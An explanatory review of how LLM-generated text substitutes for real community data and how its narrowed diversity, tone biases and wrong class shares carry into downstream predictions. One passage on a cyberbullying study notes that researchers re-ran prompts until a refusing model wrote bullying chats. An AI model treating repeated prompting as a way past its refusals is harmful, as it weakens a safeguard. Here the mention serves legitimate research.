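# Text Generated by Language Models as a Substitute for Real Community Data, and the Errors It Passes to Predictions

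## How generated text takes the place of a community's own words

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text, one word or fragment of a word at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. It can imitate the writing of almost any kind of person, and researchers and software developers now use it to produce material they once had to collect, such as forum posts, video comments and survey answers. A collection of this generated text, used in place of text written by people, is a *synthetic corpus*. *Real discourse* means the posts, comments and answers of an actual community, which may include some text from bots.

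People usually train a second model on the corpus, or put samples of it into a second model's instructions, and then use that model to make predictions about real people, such as which side a post takes or how a forum will receive a new rule. The model that writes the corpus is the *generator*, and the one that makes the predictions is the *downstream model*. If the generator misstates what the community thinks or how it talks, the error carries over to the downstream model. The error may go unnoticed because each generated post looks plausible on its own.

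### Why people generate community text

The most common reason for using generated text instead of a community's own words is money. Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024), in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*, reviewed early studies that replaced human participants with model output and found that most aimed to overcome a scarcity of data. Data are scarce in social research mostly because recruiting people takes money and time. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026), a comparison of real and generated posts from the social network X, also cites easier ethical compliance and larger scale as reasons.

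Legal and access limits can also lead researchers to use generated text in place of real posts. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) introduces a test of how well models classify social media posts and uses invented posts throughout. Real posts raise questions of user consent, platform terms of service and European data protection law, and republishing a recognisable person's words can do harm. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) point out in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that much social media is also behind a login, where the public web crawls that supply a large part of models' training text cannot reach it.

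Some researchers want to run experiments that would be unethical to run on people. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) starts from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks they pose to civic debate. Simulated users let researchers test a different ranking system without involving real users, although the paper calls for checking the simulation against real posts first. Generated text can also add examples of rare categories, as when a developer has too few fearful comments to train a classifier and generates more.

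### From prompt to prediction

Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, describe every stage of their pipeline for generating text. They began with over 2 million real comments under YouTube videos about news, pop culture and technology. The comments date from mid-2018 to mid-2019, before language models could have written many of them. A clustering program sorted each video's comments into eight or nine "aspects", such as technical comparisons or in-jokes, and a short description of each aspect was the seed for new text.

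For each video, up to about 15 models from a pool of 35 then generated text. Each model received a *prompt*, the written instruction that a user gives a model, with details of the video and, in some set-ups, one aspect to write about. Telling a model which person, community or point of view to speak for is called *conditioning*. Simpler pipelines use a single model and a line or two of instruction.

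The team then filtered the text by removing duplicates and near-duplicates, checking readability, and scoring how predictable the text was to a reference model. Tripto and colleagues found that standard filters favour structured, informative text over social chatter.

They trained BERT, an older and smaller language model that researchers often use to classify text, to label comments as neutral or as one of six emotions, then tested it on comments by real people. Overall, BERT scored 0.62 to 0.64 after training on generated comments and 0.64 after training on human ones. These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. For fear, the score rose from 0.46 with human comments alone to 0.61 with human and generated comments together, which is the strongest support for using generated text to supplement rare classes. However, the aspects given to the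 generators came from real comments under the same videos, so the generated text still depended on the community's own data for its topics.

### How a model picks the next word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the central step in generating text with the words "So long and thanks for". The model gives a probability to each word that might follow, such as 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A sampling program draws one word at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. The model actually works with *tokens*, which may be whole words or parts of words. A paragraph takes a hundred or more such draws, so the same prompt usually yields a different paragraph each time.

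*Temperature* is a setting that controls how strongly the program favors likely words. The program raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the program repeats this calculation at every position in the text. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures make them more even. At 0.5, the program squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which in the textbook example raises "all" from 44 to 58 percent and lowers "that" from 8 to 2 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely word approaches 1, as *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) explains.

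The first and largest round of training produces a *base model*, which is good at continuing any sort of text but poor at doing what a user asks. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, specific set of texts, and *post-training* is the series of such steps that turns a base model into an assistant. Stoltz and colleagues describe the usual steps. Instruction tuning trains the model on written requests paired with suitable responses. In preference tuning, people compare two responses and choose the more helpful or more harmless one, and the training rewards the model for output of the kind they chose. Some models go through another stage that rewards verifiable answers in mathematics or code.

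### Why the output comes out narrower

*Narrowing* means that generated text varies less than real text, even where the average is right. Low temperature causes some of it, because it favours likely words at every position. But much of the narrowing happens before sampling starts, so raising the temperature restores little of the lost variety. When Tripto and colleagues varied the sampling settings of a single model, the gains in diversity were not statistically significant.

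*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base and assistant versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, at the neutral temperature of 1. Across 200 questions, ten answers to the same question fell into an average of 9.26 distinct groups for the base model and 3.58 for the assistant. The questions come from a test of truthfulness, so part of the drop may be the assistant settling on correct answers. That is no loss in a question-answering tool, but it is a problem when the model stands in for a crowd. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, and that the gap widened over successive generations of the Qwen models.

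*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures diversity in copies of Olmo 3 that its developers released from each stage of post-training. Averaged over 15 tasks, the ordinary assistant lost 38 percent of the base model's diversity of meaning in instruction tuning, a further 23 in preference tuning and 5 in the last stage. A reasoning version, whose instruction examples came from only two other models, lost 62 percent in instruction tuning. Variety of vocabulary held steady or rose throughout, so counting the distinct words in a synthetic corpus would not reveal the loss.

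Preference tuning can also turn a slight majority preference into a nearly unanimous one. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the mathematics. Training maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model. The best solution multiplies the base probability of each answer by exp(β × reward), where β grows as the penalty weakens. Suppose that 55 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B and the base model gives both equal chances. If the reward gap equals the logarithm of the raters' odds, as common reward models assume, the tuned model gives A 55 percent of the time with β = 1, 88 percent with β = 10, and 98 percent with β = 20. Low temperature raises odds to a power in the same way, but preference tuning changes the model itself.

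When a model's text favors one side, the obvious remedy is to ask it for the other. Dierking and colleagues tested how well this works after fine-tuning models toward one end of a value scale, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that end on nearly all new questions. They also got steadily worse at answering for the opposite end on request, mostly because they lost the ability to identify which answer matched it. Real post-training has many aims, so these deliberately one-sided experiments show how this ability can be lost, but not how much of it is lost in commercial products.

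Human ratings shift a model's tone as well as its opinions. Raters asked to choose the more helpful or more harmless response seldom choose sneers, rants or one-word dismissals, all of which are common on forums, so the resulting assistant tends to write polite, balanced paragraphs. Some registers are already scarce in the training data because developers remove hate-speech forums and adult pages from the web text.

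A forum's comments come from many people with their own habits and grudges, while comments generated by one model all come from a single source. Tripto and colleagues found that two comments from the same model resemble each other more than comments from two different models do. Mixing models therefore increased variety, by a lot at first and then by less and less, though models from the same company tended to produce similar text. No mixture was as varied as the human comments.

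Researchers disagree about how deeply convergence is built into language models. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that post-training only brings out preferences the base model already has. They fine-tuned a base model on general instructions plus a few dozen metaphors, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model still chose a river most often, in 48 percent of its answers. It adopted the sandwich metaphor only when the training data included five to seven copies of it.

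Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) report more hopeful results in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measured how often two answers to the same prompt match. On three large social surveys, three of their four models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did, but after enough fine-tuning on real answers all four came close to the human rate. On programming tasks, some models started out more varied than human programmers. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the amount of real text, since one odd example changes little and a large sample changes a lot. But this fix requires real answers from the population in question, which people use a synthetic corpus to avoid collecting.

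### A forum with three stances

On a hypothetical forum, 60 percent of replies support a proposal, 30 percent are unsure and 10 percent oppose it. If a language model has learned these shares exactly and is run at temperature 0.5, the program squares each share and divides it by the sum of the squares, 0.46.

| Stance | Share on the forum | Squared | Share after rescaling | Replies per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
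| Support | 60% | 0.36 | 78% | 783 |
| Unsure | 30% | 0.09 | 20% | 196 |
| Oppose | 10% | 0.01 | 2% | 22 |

Although the generator matched the community exactly, one sampling setting cut the number of opponents in the corpus from the 100 the forum would supply to about 22.

This treats a stance as a single choice, whereas real temperature acts word by word, and the difference can be large. Suppose the opening words settle the stance. Supporters open in twelve different ways and the unsure in six, each used in 5 percent of all replies, while every opponent uses the same slogan. At 10 percent, the slogan is the most common single opening, so squaring the probabilities and rescaling them raises the opponents' share to 18 percent. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves in general that low-temperature sampling is not the same as sharpening the distribution over whole texts. In a two-token example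 from Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, sharpening whole answers leaves 0.213 of the probability on those that begin with an uncertain token, while the equivalent temperature leaves 0.308. Low temperature therefore favours common wordings, and a minority view shrinks only to the extent that its wordings are uncommon.

A *distribution distance* measures the gap between forum and corpus as a single number, which is zero when their distributions are identical. The simplest is total variation, the fraction of replies that would have to change stance to make the two match, here 0.18. The Wasserstein distance also counts how far each reply has to move. If support, unsure and oppose are one step apart on a scale, the distance is 0.26 steps per reply. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. Measured in bits, it runs from 0 to 1, and here it is 0.036.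 Tripto and colleagues use it to compare, among other things, the lengths of real and generated comments.

Most of the opposition is missing from the corpus, even though that last figure looks negligible. A distance also doesn't show whether a corpus is more varied or more uniform than the forum. Skobelev and colleagues use a measure that does, based on how often two random replies take the same stance. Here they do so 65 percent of the time in the corpus and 46 percent of the time on the forum, a ratio of 1.4. Any ratio above 1 means the corpus is less varied than the forum.

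### How an error in the corpus reaches a prediction

Wrong class shares cause the most direct errors. Suppose the downstream model must decide whether a new post from the real forum opposes the proposal, and the post contains a phrase twelve times as common among opponents as among everyone else. Given the true share of 10 percent, there is a 57 percent chance that the writer is an opponent. A model trained on the generated corpus, where opponents make up 2.2 percent, estimates 21 percent and assigns the post to another class. Reweighting can correct this, but it requires knowing the true shares, and people who know them might not need the corpus in the first place.

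Reweighting cannot help with a class that is missing. In a batch of 100 generated replies with opponents at 2.2 percent, the chance that no opponent appears is about one in nine. For 100 replies from the real forum, it is about one in 38,000. A classifier trained on no examples of a class will never predict it, and a researcher who reads the batch will report a consensus.

*Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* notes that systematic analysis often finds consistent linguistic signatures in generated posts that look plausible individually. These signatures are most dangerous when a developer adds generated text to a rare class and uses only real posts for the common classes. The easiest rule for the classifier to learn is then to assign any text that sounds generated to the rare class, which works well in training but fails on real posts from that class.

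A test on synthetic posts may hide all of these faults, which a test on real posts would expose. The training and test texts share the same wrong proportions, gaps and generator fingerprints, so the score comes out too high. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* already uses a synthetic test set, in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote half of the posts. To make the test difficult, the prompt asked for posts that people would find clear but a standard classifier would get wrong. A score on that test still describes performance on two models' imitations of online commentary, without the posts that failed the labelling check. If such text is used to train the next generator, the loss can happen again.

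### The objection in principle

Most of these faults look repairable with enough care, though Rossi and colleagues doubt that care is enough. They first set out the case for using models. Grossmann and colleagues argued in 2023 that models could test theories of human behaviour at great scale and speed, and might even replace human participants in data collection. Argyle and colleagues explained that a model trained on the writing of many groups also learns their biases, so with suitable conditioning it can answer as each group would. On this view, known as algorithmic fidelity, bias is an asset. Horton treats models as cheap pilot subjects, which are wrong in the way that all economic models are wrong but still useful for finding ideas worth testing on people. Human data is not a gold standard either, since behavioural science has long relied on small and unrepresentative samples.

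Rossi and colleagues object that developers train language models to predict the next word and then adjust them to make an acceptable product, not to represent society. That adjustment works against the biases that algorithmic fidelity relies on. The models also reproduce the leanings of large groups better than those of small groups and minorities. Believability is a fair standard for a character in a computer game, but it is not evidence of what actual people would say. Some researchers have sought stronger evidence by having models re-enact famous experiments, such as Milgram's on obedience. However, the training data probably include descriptions of those experiments, and later work with people has called some of the classic results into question. Checking generated data against known results would also reject data that pointed to something fundamentally new.

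Data about a group may be scarce because its members declined to take part, or because no researcher thought to ask them. Drawing on work by Agnew and colleagues, the essay notes that participants can opt out, resist, or tell the researcher that the question rests on a misconception, a power they lose when generated answers replace theirs.

The accuracy part of this objection rests on studies that mostly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and better models or fine-tuning on real answers could address it, as the survey results of Skobelev and colleagues suggest. The argument about participation would hold even if the generated text were perfectly accurate. There is also a practical problem, because researchers can check a synthetic corpus only against real discourse, so checking is easiest where the corpus is least needed. To solve this, experiments would need to show that accuracy on questions with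 known answers carries over to questions without them. Rossi and colleagues themselves accept generated data for prototyping a study or trying out a first hypothesis.

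## Side-by-side comparisons of generated and real discussion

The most direct way to check a synthetic corpus is to compare it with what real people wrote about the same thing. Researchers have done this with political posts, video comments, replies on X and teenagers' group chats. They found differences in every comparison, but not always in the same direction. Generated posts were gloomier than real ones in one study and more cheerful in another, and they could be far too hostile or far too mild depending on the topic.

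### Tone depends on the topic

Gunjan, Benabderrahmane and Rahwan (2026), in *The Algorithmic Caricature*, collected 1,222,470 public posts about nine events from Twitter, Telegram, Reddit and YouTube. ChatGPT wrote another 566,936 posts about the same events. Its prompts described the event and asked for posts in the style of social media, sometimes from a given political role, and they contained no real posts. A program called VADER then rated the sentiment of each post from −1 to +1, using a word list and a few rules, and a classifier rated hostile language from 0 to 1. These are the averages, ordered by how far the generated posts exceeded the real ones in toxicity:

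| Event | Sentiment, real | Sentiment, generated | Toxicity, real | Toxicity, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 US election | 0.067 | −0.412 | 0.082 | 0.313 |
| January 6 Capitol attack | −0.017 | −0.382 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
| US midterm elections | 0.065 | −0.080 | 0.032 | 0.069 |
| 2020 US election | 0.012 | −0.360 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| COVID-19 pandemic | 0.078 | 0.015 | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Utah shooting | −0.035 | −0.262 | 0.098 | 0.014 |
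| End of Roe v. Wade | 0.053 | 0.154 | 0.093 | 0.003 |
| US-Iran war | −0.180 | −0.467 | 0.140 | 0.038 |
| 2020 Black Lives Matter protests | −0.077 | −0.285 | 0.154 | 0.002 |

The generated posts were more negative for every event except the 2022 abortion ruling that overturned Roe v. Wade. The overall gap was 0.47 standard deviations, and for the 2024 election it reached 0.98.

Average toxicity across all events was nearly the same for real posts (0.082) and generated ones (0.079), but the generated posts had the wrong level of hostility for almost every event. ChatGPT made them too hostile for the three elections and the Capitol attack, and left hostility out for nearly all the others. Its posts about the Black Lives Matter protests contained almost none, while the real ones ranged from friendly to vicious. These errors offset each other in the average, so a developer who checked only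 that figure would conclude that the generator reproduced hostility accurately.

Gunjan and colleagues hypothesize that safety training interacts with how people usually talk about each event, so that ChatGPT exaggerates the combative language of campaigns but tones down the anger of a protest. The prompts could also explain this pattern, because only some events had prompts with political roles, and the team attributes the odd result for Roe v. Wade to the legal register of the prompts. Since event and prompt changed together, the study cannot separate their effects.

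Gunjan and colleagues also report larger gaps for fast-moving, decentralised crises than for events that run through institutions, but their table gives this little support. The three largest gaps in sentiment are for two elections and the Capitol attack, and the largest gap in length is for the midterms, which they class as comparatively routine.

*Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* found the opposite bias in sentiment. The study compares 1,000 real replies in English and 1,000 in German with replies by Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The prompt showed the model three earlier exchanges by the same user and asked it to answer a fourth post. Although these exchanges came from political discussions, the model expressed positive emotions far more often than the real users did. It also joined more clauses with conjunctions and, unusually, covered more topics. The bias therefore depends on the model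 and on what the prompt asks it to do, so developers can't apply a standard correction to generated text, such as shifting every sentiment score upwards.

The same study shows that a similarity score can easily hide such a bias. The score compares the average features of two sets of replies, and a score of 1 means that the averages point in exactly the same direction. The prompted replies scored 0.97 in both languages on topic, emotion and sentiment combined, even though they were visibly more cheerful than the real ones. Because the score uses only averages, it also doesn't measure whether the generated replies vary less than real ones.

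The crisis comparison has several limits. All the generated posts came from one company's chat interface at its default settings, so the temperature is unknown. The team produced them between March 2025 and May 2026 and lists the model as "ChatGPT 4/5.5", which means the model changed during that period. The real posts may include some written by bots, so the team calls them "observed" rather than human. A word-list tool also misses much of the sarcasm in political posts.

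The comparison also uses only part of the corpus. The confidence intervals are about as wide as 1,500 posts on each side of an event would give, and the robustness checks use samples of exactly that size. Nearly half of the real posts concern the US-Iran war, where average sentiment was −0.18. If every post counted equally, the overall average for real posts would be about −0.08, but the published figure is +0.018. Samples of 1,500 are large enough to detect gaps this big between real and generated posts, but the results for single events are more reliable than the totals.

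### Length and wording

Real posts in the crisis corpus averaged 32 words (standard deviation 55.9), and generated posts averaged 23 (standard deviation 11.3). Gunjan and colleagues stress that the spread is one-fifth as large for generated posts, and take this as proof that ChatGPT defaults to one standard length regardless of the event.

Much of that factor of five comes from a few very long posts, because standard deviation is sensitive to extremes. The middle half of post lengths spans 26 words for real posts and 15 for generated ones, 42 percent less. The median lengths are almost the same, at 23 words for real posts and 21 for generated ones. For three events with posts only from Twitter (COVID-19, Roe v. Wade and the Black Lives Matter protests), the standard deviations are 12 to 14 words for real posts and 7 to 10 for generated ones.

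The midterm figures look odd because the team lists Twitter as the only source, yet the real posts average 55 words with a standard deviation of 100. Twitter's limit in 2022 was 280 characters, or roughly 50 words, so the sample must contain something besides ordinary tweets. Where the platforms match, the narrowing is closer to a factor of one and a half than to five.

The real and generated posts also differed in wording. For each event, the team ranked the words and word pairs most characteristic of each set. Real posts stood out for named people, local references and slang, while generated posts stood out for abstract or dramatic political language. A downstream model trained on the generated posts would have few examples of the names and nicknames people use to refer to an event.

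### What mixing models and prompting by aspect repair

Tripto and colleagues asked how much of the missing variety a better set-up can restore. They report a human corpus of over 2 million YouTube comments, but their breakdown by channel adds up to 1,114,214 (518,718 on news, 326,542 on pop culture and 268,954 on technology). The larger figure may include comments that they later filtered out, though they do not explain the difference.

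They generated comments for each video with one model or with several, and with or without the discussion aspects in the prompt. In every prompt, they asked for comments that sounded as if different users had written them, and the generated comments matched the real ones in length. They then measured three things. *Dispersion* is how much the comments in a set differ from one another. *Coverage* is how much of what real people wrote has a counterpart in the generated set. *Alignment* is the distance between the distributions of the real and generated sets, so lower is better.

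| Measure | Real comments | One model | One model, varied sampling | Several models | One model with aspects | Several models with aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion of meaning | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Distance from real meanings | – | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Dispersion of tone | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Distance from real tone | – | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
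| Repeated expressions | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Aspects mainly correct what the comments are about. One model with aspects made up a little over half of the shortfall in dispersion of meaning, and adding more models made up only slightly more. Mixing models mainly corrects tone, meaning the blend of joking, angry, sarcastic and formal comments. With aspects alone, the distance from real comments in tone stayed at 0.07, while using several models reduced it to 0.05 with or without aspects. This is a little surprising, since some aspects described a manner of speaking, such as excited fan reactions. Apparently, it is easier to change a single model's subject than its tone.

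Several models without aspects produced text slightly more varied in tone than real people's. High dispersion therefore does not guarantee realism, and a developer also needs to measure the distance between the generated and real text.

Tripto and colleagues also prove a result that explains why adding models soon stops helping. In the simplest case, K models each write an equal share of the comments, so two comments drawn at random come from the same model with probability 1/K. If comments from different models are less alike than comments from the same model by ε, the mixture is more varied than a typical single model by (1 − 1/K) × ε. This gain is 50 percent of ε with two models, 80 percent with five, and 93 percent with fifteen. In the experiment, mixing models added 0.03 to the dispersion of meaning, compared with an original shortfall of 0.09. On this reasoning, a hundred more models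 of the same kind would add almost nothing.

Changing the sampling settings helped least. Varying them for a single model moved the dispersion of meaning from 0.56 to 0.57 and made the comments more repetitive. But this was a weak test, because no variant sampled more randomly than the baseline. The baseline already ran at a temperature of about 1, and the variants used temperatures between 0.3 and 1, often also restricting the draw to the most likely words. The experiment leaves open whether a higher temperature would add variety.

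Diversity fell in both human and generated comments as the team added more under a video, because later comments increasingly repeated earlier ones. Some of the generated mixtures matched or beat the human comments in small sets, but their diversity then fell faster. This is probably because a model asked for a list of comments can easily make the first dozen distinct, but starts repeating itself sooner than a crowd does. A developer who inspects twenty comments before generating twenty thousand is therefore likely to overestimate how diverse the full set will be.

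Two features of the design probably make the generated comments look better than they are. First, the team compared them with well-liked human comments, after removing the longest 5 percent and the most toxic ones. A fuller sample of real commenters would probably be more varied. Second, the aspects came from the same human comments that the team used to evaluate the generated ones. With the aspects, a single model's comments fell into clusters containing 92 percent of the human comments, up from 73 percent. But a cluster counted as reached if even one generated comment fell into it, and the team used the same text-embedding model, a program that converts texts into positions based on their meaning, both to find the aspects and to score the coverage. On a stricter measure, only 38 percent of human comments had a close generated counterpart, up from 23 percent.

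Tripto and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in a second test. They took around 300 videos from November 2025 to early January 2026, later than their generators' training data, and had GPT-5.2 guess the aspects from each video's details without seeing any comments. Several models given the guessed aspects reached a dispersion of 0.62 against 0.65 for real comments on news, 0.64 against 0.64 on pop culture, and 0.60 against 0.63 on technology. On news, the clusters they reached contained 94 percent of human comments, up from 77 percent without aspects. The remedy therefore doesn't require having the community's comments in advance, which makes it useful where people most want synthetic data. However, the planner still received the number and typical lengths of the real comments, and some of the real comments from that period may be machine-written.

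Where real text is available, fine-tuning on a modest amount of it improves generated text more than clever prompting does. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 5,000 real exchanges per language, which took about 100 minutes on one graphics processor. The similarity between how generated and real replies clustered by meaning rose from 0.80 to 0.97 in German and from 0.90 to 0.96 in English. This agrees with what Skobelev and colleagues found for surveys, and the approach has the same drawback.

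### What survives in a conversation

Generated comments can have the right variety and still misrepresent how people treat each other. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* using cyberbullying, where much of the meaning depends on the order of messages and the roles of the speakers. They compared 10 group chats by teenagers, totaling 2,192 messages, with 40 chats each by GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama-3.3-70B. The teenagers and the models worked from the same four scenarios, including one about a shy boy who invites his classmates to see him dance ballet. When a model refused to write bullying, the researchers repeated the prompt until it complied.

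The models reproduced the broad structure of the teenagers' chats well. Bullies, victims and their supporters each took up nearly the same share of the conversation as in the real chats. In the chats from all three models, as in the real ones, bullies issued more commands and accusations than victims did. In the real chats, these made up 9.1 percent of bullies' messages and 4.8 percent of victims'. Victims said "I" more often, and bullies swore more.

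The generated chats did not reproduce the finer behaviour in the teenagers' chats. In the real chats, about a quarter of the messages from the victim's friends contained an apology or a defence, compared with 81 percent in Llama's chats and 99 percent in Grok's. These generated friends almost never joked, whereas the real ones did so in 5 percent of their messages. Hostility in the real chats rose and fell several times, then eased towards the end. In Grok's chats it tended to move in the opposite direction, and in GPT-4o's and Llama's it followed the real pattern only loosely.

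Each model also made different errors. GPT-4o toned the abuse down so much that expert raters found no bullying in a third of its excerpts. Grok's bullies swore more than four times as much as the real ones (37.6 against 8.7 on the study's scale). Llama came closest to the real amount of hostility overall but made the roles less distinct. The choice of generator therefore affects which errors the data contains, at least among these three models, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

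Distribution distances can also hide errors in the overall level of toxicity. By the Jensen-Shannon divergence, Grok matched the real division of toxicity among the roles better than the other two models, but its level of toxicity was the furthest from the real one. The divergence here compares only each role's share of the toxicity, so it would be zero even if every generated speaker were three times as hostile as the real counterpart.

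The teenagers' chats that Kazemi and colleagues call authentic are also role-play, with each participant assigned a part, so the study compares acted bullying with generated bullying. The sample of ten conversations is small, and two of the four scenarios account for three quarters of its messages. Human experts labelled the types of abuse in the teenagers' chats, while GPT-4o labelled them in the generated ones, which could explain some of the differences between types. The results on apologies, jokes and hostility over time are more reliable because the same software labelled both sets of chats.

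### Why single threads fool readers

Despite all these differences, people in one experiment often mistook generated discussions for real ones. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed participants a Reddit post with two threads of replies side by side, equal in length and structure. Real users had written one thread, and either Llama 3 70B or GPT-4o had written the other from a simple prompt to behave like Reddit users. Across 1,205 choices by 203 people, participants took the generated thread for the human one 39 percent of the time.

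Readers chose between two threads, so a perfect imitation would fool them 50 percent of the time, and the observed 39 percent is not far from that ceiling. If readers either recognise the real thread or guess, their 61 percent success rate means that they recognised it in about 22 percent of pairs. They found the human thread 66 percent of the time against GPT-4o and 56 percent against Llama, which by the same reasoning means that they recognised it in 32 and 12 percent of pairs. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's polish as a commercial assistant gives it away, and that Llama may have learned from more social media text.

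Longer threads did not reliably help readers tell generated discussion from real discussion. Readers did best with eight comments and performed close to chance with sixteen, perhaps because they tired, though only the eight-comment result differed clearly from the single-comment result. Of the 58 most successful readers, most cited style, especially the lack of sarcasm and humour. Some complained that the generated comments were too long, but the models had been instructed to match the human word counts, so these readers were probably reacting to over-explaining.

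Judges in the other studies were fooled in similar ways. Tripto and colleagues had two people rate sets of ten comments from 1 to 5. Comments generated with several models and aspects scored 3.98 for diversity, against 4.12 for real comments, a gap too small to be reliable. The gap in naturalness was larger, at 3.60 against 4.28, and comments from a single model without aspects scored only 2.74. Language models acting as judges rated the naturalness of all the sets about equally, so a developer who relies on a model to check realism may overlook the fault that people notice most. In the cyberbullying study, three experts gave Llama's excerpts 4.36 for realism and the teenagers' 4.38, even though the friends in Llama's chats defended the victim about three times as often as real friends did.

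The raters were careful, but most faults that matter for a corpus concern how often something happens, and a short thread carries little information about that. On the hypothetical forum described earlier, 10 percent of real replies oppose a proposal, compared with 2.2 percent of generated ones. A thread of eight replies contains no opposition 43 percent of the time on the real forum and 84 percent of the time in the generated corpus, so a reader who sees no opposition in eight replies learns little about where they came from. With a thousand replies from each source, the expected counts of opposing replies are 100 and 22, and the difference is easy to see.

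The same arithmetic applies to tone. Suppose someone must use only sentiment scores to decide whether a set of posts is real or generated, and the scores follow bell curves 0.47 standard deviations apart, the overall gap in the crisis corpus. The best possible guess is right 59 percent of the time with one post, 77 percent with the average of 10 posts, and 99 percent with the average of 100. A small difference that is hard to detect in a single post becomes obvious in bulk because averaging reduces random variation but leaves the bias unchanged.

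Software can also find more in a single text than a casual reader does. The X reply study trained a classifier to sort individual replies into real, prompted and fine-tuned. It identified prompted replies with an F1 score of 0.83 in German and 0.80 in English, and a version that looked only at which words appeared did almost as well. Fine-tuned replies were much harder to identify, with scores of 0.69 and 0.64, but random guessing among three equal groups would score 0.33. Bouleimen and colleagues cite similar work by Pagan and colleagues, who used classifiers to compare generated and human replies on social media. Pagan and colleagues found differences in emotion and style that shrank with more context in the prompt and with fine-tuning but did not disappear.

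Passing a reader test is therefore weak evidence that generated text can serve as data. It matters more to a platform worried about fake users, because fake users aim to fool one reader at a time.

### Whether a difference matters for prediction

None of these comparisons shows which differences would make predictions worse, and there is evidence that the size of a difference is a poor guide to its effect. Kazemi and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which models trained on generated conversations detected cyberbullying almost as well as models trained on real ones. A detector can perhaps work when trained on insults that are too frequent or too crude, as long as they still look like insults. But a system that forecasts when a quarrel will die down would need training data that captures how hostility rises and falls, which the generators got wrong.

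Similarly, YouTube comments generated by several models were more varied than comments from one, but the emotion classifier trained on them did slightly worse, at 0.62 against 0.63. Conversely, a fault that looks small in a table could be serious, like the missing opponents on the hypothetical forum. The only way to find out whether a difference matters is to train a model on the generated text and test it on real people.

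## Models trained on generated text and tested on real people

Researchers test whether the differences between generated and real text affect a model's predictions by training one copy of the model on each kind of text and scoring both copies on real text that neither has seen. They use the same number of examples and the same training settings for both copies, so that a difference in score comes from the training text.

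*Evaluating Synthetic Data Generation from User Generated Text* (Chim, Ive and Liakata, 2024) describes two forms of the experiment. In substitution, generated posts replace all the real ones used to train the model and to check its progress during training, and real posts appear only in the final test. This suits a team that may not send its users' posts to an outside computer. In augmentation, researchers add generated posts to the real ones, which can help even when the generated posts would be a poor replacement. They may first discard half or nine tenths of the real posts to imitate a shortage.

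The difficulty of the task also affects the result. Chim and colleagues trained classifiers on real posts that programs had rewritten one at a time. Rewrites that kept more of the original meaning and style were better substitutes for the real posts. But adding rewrites did not clearly help classifiers label short texts as positive or negative, which the team attributes to the task being easy for current models. A good score on such an easy task is weak evidence that a corpus resembles the community's own writing.

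### Sarcasm and insults

Sarcasm is hard to classify because the same words can be sincere or mocking. In *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had ChatGPT write sarcastic and ordinary texts, trained a small classifier on them, and tested it on real tweets. A simple prompt produced texts on few topics, with crude sarcasm that often opened with "Oh" or "Wow".

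The team tried three remedies. *Grounding* puts a real tweet into the prompt and asks for similar texts or a rewrite. A *taxonomy* prompt has the model list kinds of sarcasm and then write examples of each. *Filtering* removes texts that a detector, trained to tell generated texts from real ones, classifies as generated. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which gives the rare class as much weight as the common one. The last column is the share of each training set that a detector classified as real.

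| Training text | Macro-F1 on real tweets | Taken for real |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.48 | 4% |
| Grounding, similar texts | 0.55 | 13% |
| Grounding, rewrites | 0.55 | 15% |
| Grounding and taxonomy | 0.51 | 20% |
| Grounding and filtering | 0.26 | 56% |
| Real tweets | 0.60 | 95% |

Grounding recovered a little over half of the loss. It needs real tweets, but they don't have to be labeled. Filtering produced by far the most convincing generated texts, although Veselovsky and colleagues warn that the 56 percent is partly circular, since the same criteria were used to filter the texts and to judge them. The classifier trained on the filtered texts did worse than a program that calls every tweet sincere, which would score 0.43. The classifier's accuracy was 27 percent on a test where about a quarter of the tweets were sarcastic, so it must have called nearly everything sarcastic,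 perhaps because the filter removed most of the sincere examples.

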